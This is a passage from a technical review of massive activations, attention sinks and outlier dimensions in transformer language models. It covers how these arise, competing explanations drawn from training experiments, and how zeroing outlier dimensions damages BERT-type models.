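They consider the assumption roughly true only for Llama-2-7B, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues analysed in detail. Their own explanation starts from the input to the block. They fed five random tokens into Llama-3.2-1B, the first of which was the Czech word "stejně". Its normalised input contained the single large entry already described, 8.807. At the other four tokens, the same dimension held 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029. Only the first token left the block with massive activations, which were around 400.

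To test whether this dimension was responsible, the researchers replaced the input with random numbers, most of them small and a few very large. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest number into this dimension, but not when they moved it into either of two other dimensions. Larger maximum values produced larger spikes, from about 40 to about 400.

A theorem explains the pattern. Let $x$ be the value in input dimension $i$, and hold the rest of the input fixed. As $x$ grows, the output of the block approaches

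$$y = x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j + o(x^2), \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, rescaled to length 1, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$. In words, a large value in one dimension opens some gates and closes the others. Each open unit contributes its own column of $W_{\text{down}}$, multiplied by the square of the input and by a constant that depends only on the weights. For a large negative $x$, the units with negative gate weights open instead, which is why the trigger has a fixed sign in each model.

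In Llama-3.2-1B, one column has 99.98% of the total squared weight $\sum_j\alpha_j^2$, and that column is almost zero outside a few dimensions. The output is therefore nearly equal to that column scaled by $x^2$. An input of 8.8 and an output of 400 imply a constant of about $400/8.8^2 \approx 5.2$ for the largest dimension. If the formula held at smaller values, an input of 4.4 would yield about 100, and the second token's input of 0.814 would yield about 3.4.

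The two accounts are closer than they appear in the table. The cosine and length ratio cover all of the thousands of intermediate units, but the spike depends on only a few. SiLU can change most of the gate values drastically, as it does in the Qwen models, while barely changing those few. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input, and a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ set its fixed shape. One of the two columns that Mao and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B belongs to the same unit that Li and colleagues had found by looking for unusually large gate and up weights. A single gating dimension is the special case in which the trigger direction $s$ lies along one coordinate.

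The trigger direction probably does not lie exactly along one coordinate. In ten ordinary sentences, Mao and colleagues replaced the gating value of the first token and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 with the original value of 8.8, and it stayed there for every replacement down to −2.5, including zero. It dropped to 0.46, and the massive activations disappeared, only when the value was below about −7.5. For comparison, perfectly even attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29 in a ten-token text, since early tokens have few others to attend to. A large value in this dimension is thus enough to cause a spike, but the sink can form without one. Perhaps the trigger direction has smaller components in other dimensions, and a strongly negative value is needed to outweigh them.

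### Normalisation before the amplifier

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* how the input to the amplifier can become so uneven. In Qwen3-4B, they traced massive activations to layer 7, which they call the "massive emergence layer". In earlier layers, the normalisation step before the feed-forward block produced vectors of similar length for all tokens. In layer 7, it produced a much longer vector for the first token, because that token's large entries fell on dimensions with large gains. The same effect lengthens the vectors of delimiters in the first layers.

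They then removed each component of the layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, the massive activations still appeared and persisted but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token's values still rose in the middle of the network and then faded. The feed-forward block therefore seems to be the main source of the massive activations, while normalisation determines much of their size. However, later blocks can produce a weaker spike without that feed-forward block.

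Shi and colleagues found such a layer in all ten models they list. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they place it where Sun, Canziani and colleagues do, although the second group found that two successive feed-forward blocks build up the spike in Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues put the emergence layer at 6, and at 7 in the version trained to follow instructions, but Peng and colleagues found that the first token has its large, fixed hidden state after only two layers. The norm of this token keeps growing after it first jumps, so the layer identified may depend on which increase one counts.

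### The plateau and the cancellation

Once a massive activation is in the residual stream, later layers don't have to maintain it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle blocks add values to the affected dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), small networks without residual connections still developed massive activations in early layers, but they largely did not reach later layers.

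The direction of the hidden state also stays the same. Peng and colleagues derive how much a small change $\delta$ to a hidden state $h$ alters its normalised version:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h+\delta) - \mathrm{Norm}(h) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}$$

Only $\delta_\perp$, the part of the change at right angles to $h$, has any effect, and it is divided by the root mean square of $h$. They use the formula to explain stability during training, but it applies equally to whatever a middle block adds. With massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547, the root mean square is about 48, so an addition that would noticeably turn an ordinary hidden state barely turns this one. Shi and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's hidden state kept almost the same direction from layer to layer in texts from about ten to more than 1,000 tokens long.

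Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of the same size and opposite sign to the same dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, a feed-forward block in layer 31 does this, using the same kind of large quadratic forms as the one in layer 2. In Qwen3-14B, an attention block does it. The match has to be close, because an error of 1% on a value of 2,600 would leave 26, still more than 100 times the median. Without any cancellation, the final normalisation would shrink everything else in the token's hidden state just before the model predicts the next token. In Qwen3-4B, though, Shi and colleagues saw massive activations return on the first token in the last two layers, and they do not explain why.

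### From a spike to an attention sink

Each attention block between the rise and the fall reads a normalised copy of the hidden state. In the Llama-2-7B example, one token's spike was more than three times as large as the other's, but normalisation nearly removes that difference. Under the same pairing as before and with the gains set to 1, magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 become about 55.1 and 32.5, while 802 and 477 become about 55.0 and 32.7. Only the ratio between the two dimensions survives, and the amplifier fixes that ratio. The two tokens, a word and a full stop, therefore become nearly the same vector, with two large entries and thousands close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in Llama-2-7B, where the cosine similarities between spike tokens rise to almost 1 after the amplifying block.

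A head multiplies this vector by its key matrix $W_K$. Since nearly all the entries are negligible, the key is approximately

$$k \approx \sum_{i\in C} \tilde h_i\,w_i$$

where $C$ is the set of affected dimensions and $w_i$ is the column of $W_K$ that reads dimension $i$. Llama-2-7B has two such dimensions, one positive and one negative, so the key of every spike token is close to $55\,w_a - 33\,w_b$ before the model adds information about position. It contains almost nothing about the word or the prompt. The head has in effect a constant key, and its query matrix can be adapted to it in training.

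In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The spike token therefore gets a higher score whatever the text is about, and softmax turns the difference into a large share of attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if the other 999 tokens have equal scores, the spike token gets 90% of the attention weight when its score is 9.1 higher than theirs. In other heads, the queries are no closer to the constant key than to the rest, and no sink forms.

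The timing mostly fits this account. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps in the third layer, the first to receive the enlarged hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, the sink is clear in layer 8, right after the emergence layer. But Shi and colleagues also observed a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that creates the spike. They attribute this earlier sink to a first-token direction that is already rigid by then.

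### Other routes in GPT-2 and Mistral

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so it does not need attention to identify the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into massive activations. GPT-2's queries also include a learned bias that adds the same amount to a given token's attention score whichever token is attending. This bias favours keys that draw on exactly the dimensions with massive activations.

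The researchers tested this on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code. In the intact model, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56% of their attention on average. Zeroing the parts of the key matrices that read the three affected dimensions lowered this share to 37%, while doing the same for three random dimensions did not change it. Removing the query bias lowered the share to 25%, and giving the first token the second token's position vector lowered it to less than 2%. In GPT-2, the massive activations therefore account for part of the sink, and the position vector accounts for nearly all of it. Many newer models develop sinks without query biases or learned position vectors, so the GPT-2 mechanism cannot be universal either.

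Mistral-7B's attention sink depends on the start-of-text marker. Peng and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first position more than 30% of their attention. When they removed the marker, this share fell from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, with noticeable changes only in the first two layers, and from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. They suggest that Mistral's sliding-window attention is responsible, because later tokens soon cannot attend to the first one, so the model gains little from learning a sink based on position. The marker's embedding triggers the sink instead.

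## Why training produces outliers and attention sinks

A newly initialised transformer has neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Both appear during training, so they must either help the model predict text or be a by-product of something that does. Researchers have proposed seven main explanations, which disagree partly because some concern sinks and others concern large values.

Training runs are better evidence here than ablations of finished models, because a model that trained with an outlier may depend on it even if it could have learned to do without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-type model with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training many times, changing one setting each time. The table shows ten of these runs. The sink ratio is roughly the fraction of attention heads in which the first token's average share of the attention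 passes a threshold, commonly 30%.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
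| Older feed-forward block without a gate | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Neither peak activation nor sink ratio is a good guide to how well a model predicts text. Among the runs with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1, the peak activation varies from 153 to 38,470 and the sink ratio from 6% to 69%. Large activations also don't require a gated feed-forward block. The older, ungated design produces peaks of about the same size, and a model made only of attention blocks reaches 637 by adding up smaller contributions over many layers.

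### Heads with nothing to contribute

Softmax forces even a head with nothing to contribute to put its attention somewhere. Cancedda explains attention sinks this way, but the explanation goes back at least to 2023, when Xiao and colleagues proposed it for language models and Bondarenko and colleagues made a similar case for BERT and image models in *Quantizable Transformers*. If a head puts 90% of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, all the other tokens share the remaining 10%, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

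If this is right, a head with an off switch should not need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built such a switch. They multiplied the output $Y$ of each head by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $X$ is the normalised hidden state of the current token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Versions of a 15-billion-parameter model were trained on 400 billion tokens each. The peak in the table is the largest activation after each layer, averaged over the layers.

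| Gate | First token's share of attention | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One for every entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| One for every entry, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
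| One for every entry, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the best evidence for the explanation. Its gate depends on the input, like the successful one, but can never close, and the sink stays almost as strong as in the model without a gate. The successful gates are nearly closed most of the time, and the one in the second row has an average value of 0.116.

Perplexity also improved in the last row, so a gate has benefits beyond removing the sink. Without a gate, the matrix that computes the values and the matrix that maps a head's output back to the hidden state combine into a single linear map. Any nonlinear step between them lets the pair compute more functions. Just normalising each head's output lowered perplexity to 5.847.

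In the 7B runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a gate replaced the sink only if it could respond to the context. The sink ratio was still 41% with a gate that depended on the token's position and 31% with one that depended on the token's embedding. Gates computed from the current hidden state lowered it to 4–6%, as long as each head had its own gate. Sinks therefore seem to work as a makeshift gate that turns a head on or off depending on the context.

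Softmax's sum-to-one rule is not enough to produce attention sinks. With softmax unchanged, the sink ratio fell to 13% when the researchers counted the prediction error only from position 1,024 onwards, and to 5.8%, at a perplexity of 10.0, when they counted only positions 2,048 to 6,144. They conclude that sinks mainly help certain heads concentrate on nearby tokens and ignore distant ones, which is useful when the training data includes short contexts. To form a sink, a head also needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others. With the total size of the attention block fixed, 512 heads of dimension 8 gave a sink ratio of 11%, and 16 heads of dimension 256 gave 52%.

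### Missing bias terms

Sun, Chen and colleagues start from a different gap in the architecture. Many neural network layers add a learned constant, called a bias, to their output, but Llama's attention has no such term. They split a head's output for token $i$ into the part that comes from the set $C$ of tokens with massive activations and the part that comes from all other tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\in C} a_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j\notin C} a_{ij}v_j$$

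In Llama-2-7B, the first sum is nearly identical for every token in the text and much the same in other texts, so the model has in effect built a bias out of existing tokens. This could also explain why it uses the first token, which is available to every later one, and full stops, which have little meaning to lose. The delay of a few layers may give attention time to copy any meaning these tokens carry to other tokens.

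*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions another view, that the model stores information in the sink to collect later. The near-constant values are evidence against this, at least for tokens with massive activations, and an experiment with image models is too. Darcet and colleagues had added extra "register" tokens to these models and suggested that the registers gather information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's hidden state, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. The largest model still classified 87.0% of test images correctly, and the smallest model's accuracy dropped only from 81.9% to 81.7%.

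*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* tests the bias explanation directly by training three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start of each text, and one with explicit biases. In the third model, every head has an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, which take part in attention as if they belonged to an additional token. All three models reached the same performance, but only the one with explicit biases had no massive activations.

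Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same reduction in GPT-2, but throughout training the model did worse than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With the biases, the peak activation in a Llama-type model with one billion parameters rose from 1,416 to 1,512, and average accuracy on a set of language tasks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. Attention in that model settled on the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start-of-text marker. In GPT-2 it stayed on the extra key, so even there the biases moved the sink without removing it.

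The Llama-type model developed massive activations even though it had a bias available, so the lack of a bias cannot fully explain them. Model size does not seem to be the obstacle, since Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found neither massive activations nor attention sinks on real tokens in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with learned sinks built into its attention. Nobody has yet explained why the method works in some architectures and fails in others.

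It also matters that a constant value need not be a bias. Replacing massive activations with their averages does almost no harm, but the same would be true of a constant with some other job. If a head gives weight $a$ to a sink with value vector $v_s$, its output is

$$o_i = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,\bar v_i$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The first term is the bias, and the factor $1-a$ in the second turns the head down. Every sink does both. Since sink tokens tend to have unusually short value vectors, turning the head down is probably the larger effect.

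### Limits on mixing

Attention replaces a token's information with an average over several tokens, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. Dong and colleagues showed (2021) that a stack of attention blocks with nothing in between quickly loses almost all the differences between tokens. Barbero and colleagues argued in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (2025) that sinks help prevent this overmixing. In the formula above, the factor $1-a$ sets how much the head mixes in from the other tokens.

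*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) extends the argument that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, proposing that massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. This agrees with the forward mechanism, in which normalisation removes almost everything about the spike token's own word, so other tokens can attend to it without picking up that word's meaning. The paper also reports that when all massive activations are suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector can restore attention sinks. That makes sense if the massive activations had been keeping the sink's own content out of the mixture, since a token without a value vector has no content to pass on.

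The 7B runs give little support for extending the idea to text length, where longer texts should need stronger sinks because they have more tokens to mix. With maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the sink ratios were 42.1%, 46.3% and 46.0%, and they collapsed when training left out the short contexts. But the sink ratio counts heads above a threshold, so it would not rise if sinks grew stronger in heads already above it.

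### Rescaling through normalisation

Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that outliers serve to shrink the other dimensions of the hidden state. RMSNorm rescales every hidden state to a fixed length before it applies the gains, so a model can't reduce a block's input for some token by making all the numbers smaller. Instead, it can put a large number in one dimension, which makes the others smaller after rescaling, and give that dimension a tiny gain so that the outlier itself adds little to the input.

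Suppose that one dimension has the value $m$ and the gain $g$, and that the other dimensions have a combined length of $r$ and gains of 1. The squared length of the result is then

$$\lVert \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\rVert^2 = d\,\frac{r^2+g^2m^2}{r^2+m^2}$$

If $g$ is 1, this is always $d$. If $g$ is close to zero, it falls as $m$ grows. In that case, an outlier three times as long as the rest of the vector reduces the next block's input to about a third of its usual length.

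Trained models have gains of this kind. Qiu, Huang and colleagues use the term "residual sinks" for fixed dimensions that are large for most tokens, which resemble the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues. In one of their models, most gains are close to 1, but the gain at the residual sink is only 0.004. The outlier still has its full effect on the scale of the vector before the gain removes almost all of it.

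The idea was tested by training two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability, so a difference of 0.01 in loss changes perplexity by about 1%.

| Change | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | training failed | – |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
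| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh with gates in both places | 53 | 1.969 |

PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before normalisation, which moves the outlier out of the residual stream and into the parameters. In a larger model, one of these numbers grew to 7.19, while the ordinary gain applied to the same dimension after normalisation was 0.06. GatedNorm instead multiplies the normalised vector by a gate computed from that vector. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so no dimension's output had to be erased any more.

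Adding gated attention and GatedNorm also changed which feed-forward block worked best. Without them, SwiGLU had a loss 0.011 lower than a version with a bounded gate, and much larger outliers. With them, the bounded version's loss was lower by 0.003. The difference is very small, but it suggests that SwiGLU's advantage, for which Shazeer had no theory, comes partly from its ability to produce outliers.

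The two groups disagree most clearly about DynamicTanh, a substitute for normalisation that computes

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

for each number separately, with learned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. One dimension can't rescale another here, so an outlier would have no purpose under this explanation. Outliers did become small in every experiment. In the runs of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, however, the model only trained at a low learning rate, and its loss was 0.25 above the baseline, which means about 29% higher perplexity. (They print a gap of 0.259, but that is the distance from the model with gated attention.) Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no cost at all in a larger model, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1. Owen and colleagues are in between, with a peak of 47 and an average accuracy of 49.9% against 50.3%.

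Results with DynamicTanh probably differ because it is hard to tune. Owen and colleagues had to search for a suitable size for the initial weights, and most values gave drastically worse results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate. Zhu and LeCun, two of the four researchers who found no loss in performance, had helped to invent DynamicTanh and may have known better settings. One good result at seven billion parameters is enough to show that a model can do well without rescaling by outliers, though the failures show that this is not easy to achieve.

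Training fails when activations are capped at 100, but this is limited evidence that it needs large outliers, because the abrupt cap may itself do damage. An extra normalisation after each block reduced the 7B model's peak activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity. Another variant, which normalised only the queries and keys, had a peak of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. Rescaling depends on the ratio between the outlier and the rest of the vector, so it doesn't require values in the thousands.

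Massive activations and residual sinks also respond differently to changes in attention. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the peak activation fell from 6,000 to 510 and the massive activations disappeared, but the residual sinks remained. GPT-OSS also has residual sinks without massive activations. Softmax therefore seems to cause the extreme values on a few tokens, while normalisation seems to cause the moderately large values on most tokens.

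### Gradient pressure on the first token

The explanations so far are about what outliers do when a model reads text. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look instead at training, where the prediction error at each token sends corrections, called gradients, backwards through the network. A token's value vector receives corrections from every later token that attended to it:

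$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. In a text of 1,000 tokens where the first token gets half of all the attention, the weights $a_{ts}$ on the first token add up to 500, while those on each other token add up to about 0.5 on average. Any component that the gradients share is then about 1,000 times larger at the first token.

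A large hidden state reduces this pressure because RMSNorm scales the gradient passing back through it by a factor inversely proportional to the hidden state's root mean square. Chen and Yao suggest that attention sinks form first and concentrate the gradient on the first token, and that massive activations then develop because they reduce that gradient.

Llama-type models trained with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters showed the expected pattern. The gradients of keys, and especially of values, peaked sharply at the first token. Normalisation reduced these gradients almost exactly in inverse proportion to the size of the hidden state. Outside the first layer, the gradient was about as large when it left the attention block as when it entered.

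They then trained the same models with a change called V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

where $C$ sets the scale. Long value vectors hardly change, but short ones, which are typical of sinks, become much shorter. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$, the vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, and so does most of the gradient that passes back through it. The models kept their attention sinks, and in several layers the sinks became slightly stronger. The first token's hidden state became clearly smaller, and the prediction error was slightly lower than before.

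Chen and Yao predicted this result, but it also follows from the mixing explanation. V-scale also shrinks the sink's value vector in the forward pass, so less of the sink's content reaches other tokens and massive activations have less to block. An experiment that changed only the gradient would distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the 7B runs are also hard to explain by gradient pressure. Computing the loss only from position 1,024 onward made sinks much rarer, which should have reduced the pressure on the first token, but the peak activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Doubling the training text made sinks more common and halved the peak. Perhaps the few remaining sinks were very strong, or the peaks were on other tokens. Unless something like that is true, gradient pressure can't be the main influence on the size of massive activations, though it may still be why they begin to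 grow.

### Frequent tokens

The oldest of these explanations comes from Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022). In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, they found that values in BERT's two outlier dimensions were correlated with how often a token appeared in the training data. Tokens with large values in those dimensions also received more attention. The researchers suggested that outliers arise because language has a few extremely common tokens and many rare ones. They found no outlier dimensions in a model of protein sequences or a model of audio, each of which has only 30 to 40 different tokens.

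To look for a causal link between token frequency and outliers, researchers trained three smaller BERT models on different versions of the same text. They tested the models on MNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first version had a separator after every sentence. The model trained on it scored 79.6%, which fell to 66.9% when they zeroed its most important outlier. The second version had a separator only after every 256 tokens, making separators about ten times rarer. The third kept the frequent separators but replaced half of the other common tokens with rare ones. The model trained on this version scored 76.8%, and zeroing either of its outliers lowered its accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

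The third result supports the explanation, but Puccetti and colleagues point out that replacing words also made the text less coherent and the model worse, which alone might have made the outliers less important. The second result is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because with far fewer separators, one of the two outliers stopped mattering but the other became more important. Zeroing that one reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.

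Token frequency does not explain massive activations in newer models very well. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, even rare tokens usually become spike tokens at the start of a text. But every training text has a first position, as Sun, Chen and colleagues note, so the frequency explanation may still hold in a broader form, in which a model uses whatever is most reliably present. That would be separators and punctuation in BERT, and the first position in a Llama model.

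### The optimiser

The small experiment by Caples and Neuhaus suggests that Adam makes outliers line up with single coordinates, but it does not show that Adam makes the values large. With an optimiser that has no preferred coordinates, the first token's hidden state could still have a very large norm, spread over thousands of dimensions. Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam in 2024 to break the alignment between outliers and single coordinates by applying Adam in rotated coordinates.

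Other results show that Adam alone is not enough to produce extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used AdamW, a common variant, and got peaks from 92 to more than 42,000 depending on other choices. Qiu, Huang and colleagues reduced their peaks from 6,000 to 430 while still using Adam.

Optimiser settings affect the size of the outliers. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Without it, the peak activation in the 7B model tripled to 12,275, and perplexity and the sink ratio both got worse. Owen and colleagues rescaled the weights during training to keep their spread near a target. This lowered the peak in their Llama-type model from 1,416 to 235 and raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.5%, but attention remained concentrated on the first token. Large weights therefore seem to make massive activations larger than a sink requires.

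Sinks depend more on how well training goes. In the 7B runs, the sink ratio was 19% at the lowest learning rate, 52% at the rate with the best perplexity and 39% at the highest. Adam's $\beta_2$ setting, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects updates, had a similar effect. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 increased perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7 and lowered the sink ratio from 46% to 21%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink ratio a proxy for "optimization health". The proxy can only work within one architecture, because adding a gate nearly eliminates sinks without making the model worse.

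### What a model can do without

Attention sinks can form without massive activations. The models with DynamicTanh and with extra normalisation had far smaller peaks but still had many sinks. In the runs of Qiu, Wang and colleagues, a gate on the value vectors reduced the average peak to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention. Models can also predict well with almost no sinks. A gate on each head's output nearly removed both sinks and massive activations, and perplexity stayed the same or improved.

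Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these facts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the overlap of sinks and massive activations as an accident of the usual architecture, with no "underlying functional necessity". Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk at ICML in 2026, called outliers "essential mechanisms for high-dimensional rescaling". The results fit a position between these two. No model seems to need a value of 3,818 or a sink on its first token, but most of the successful ways to remove them add something that does a similar job. Gated attention lets heads turn off their output, and PreAffine and GatedNorm give the model another way to rescale a vector. Capping activations without adding a substitute either made training fail or raised the loss slightly, though it did much less damage in models that already had gated attention.

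DynamicTanh is the main exception, because it removes rescaling by outliers without adding a gate to replace it. It also had one of the highest sink ratios in the 7B run, 61%. Perhaps the model compensated by adjusting the strength of its attention heads more often, but no experiment has tested this.

Gates can work better than the outliers and sinks they replace. Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with gates and one without, to texts of 128,000 tokens. Before the final extension, the two scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-text skills: 79.8 with gates and 79.5 without. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt badly to changes in how a trained model represents position. Gates also allowed training at learning rates at which the standard model failed.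 Outliers may help to stabilise a model that has no gate, but they are probably not the best way to do it.

The evidence on how training without outliers affects performance has several weaknesses. Most of the comparisons rely on perplexity or loss, which can be misleading. The GPT-2 models with attention biases matched the standard model on loss but did worse on HellaSwag. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. The largest had about 25 billion parameters, only a small part of which was active for any token. All of these models learned to work without outliers from the start of training, which is very different from removing outliers from a model that has already learned to use them.

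## When a dimension is a single point of failure

A model can learn to do without outliers, but a finished model that has learned to use them may still be fragile. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its loss or corruption is enough to make the whole system fail. For an outlier in a language model, that claim has five premises:

1. The component is tiny: one dimension, a few activations or a single weight.
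2. The model fails without it, or the component multiplies a small error into a large one.
3. Nothing else in the model compensates.
4. Something can disturb the component in practice.
5. Nobody catches the damage in time.

The first three conditions are about the network itself, and ablations can largely test them. The other two depend on the hardware, who can access the weights or the prompt, and what the operator checks. A model that meets the first three may still run for years without trouble.

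### Loss and amplification

The second premise covers two faults, failure by loss and failure by amplification. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products $w_m x_m$ of a weight and an input. Suppose one input, $x_1$, is an outlier. Failure by loss occurs when $x_1$ or $w_1$ disappears, so the sum lacks a term that later layers may need. Failure by amplification occurs when $w_1$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, which changes the output by $\delta x_1$. An error of 0.01 in the weight shifts the output by 0.002 when $x_1$ is 0.2, and by 26 when $x_1$ is 2,622. This can happen even if the outlier is useless.

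Normalisation limits amplification in most places, because no normalised entry can exceed 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions before the gains are applied. But nothing rescales the feed-forward block's intermediate vector before $W_{\text{down}}$ multiplies it, so amplification there can be much larger.

The effect of an error also depends on which weight it is in, and a small error can do less harm in the weight that produces an outlier than in a neighbouring weight. Suppose that an intermediate value of 2,500 is multiplied by a weight of 1 to produce a massive activation of 2,500. An error of 0.01 in that weight changes the activation by 25, far less than its normal variation between texts in Llama-2-7B, where the standard deviation is 141. The same error in a neighbouring weight, which multiplies the same intermediate value but contributes to an ordinary dimension, adds 25 to a number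 that is usually around 0.2.

Zeroing a component tests only for loss. The evidence on amplification comes mainly from experiments with corrupted weights.

### Zeroing whole dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier gains and biases of six BERT-type models in every layer at once, then measured how well the models filled in missing words in Wikipedia text. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 random choices. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the right word, so lower is better.

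| Model | Weights zeroed | Intact | Random dimensions zeroed | Outlier dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

In RoBERTa, the typical probability of the right word fell from about 14% to 0.04%. In BERT-small it only halved, from about 10% to 5%.

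They also fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) for each of several language tests, then zeroed its two outlier dimensions. Dimension 308 mattered most for judging how similar two sentences are, where zeroing it lowered the score by 23 points, compared with 2 for judging grammar. Dimension 381 mattered most for judging grammar, with a loss of 22 points, compared with 4 for sentence similarity. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, zeroing either dimension alone lowered the score by less than four points, but zeroing both lowered it by 21, so each seems to have partly compensated for the loss of the other.

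Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base. Average accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing random pairs changed nothing. MNLI has three possible answers, so the damaged models still did much better than guessing. They found a milder effect in an image model, which lost about eight points on a test with 100 categories and almost nothing on one with ten.

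These results do not show that every unusually large dimension is critical. Puccetti and colleagues define outlier dimensions partly as those whose removal reduces MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as removing other dimensions, so removing their outliers is harmful by definition. In another BERT training run, they found two dimensions with unusually large parameters. Removing one clearly reduced accuracy from step 80,000 onwards, but removing only the other did not.

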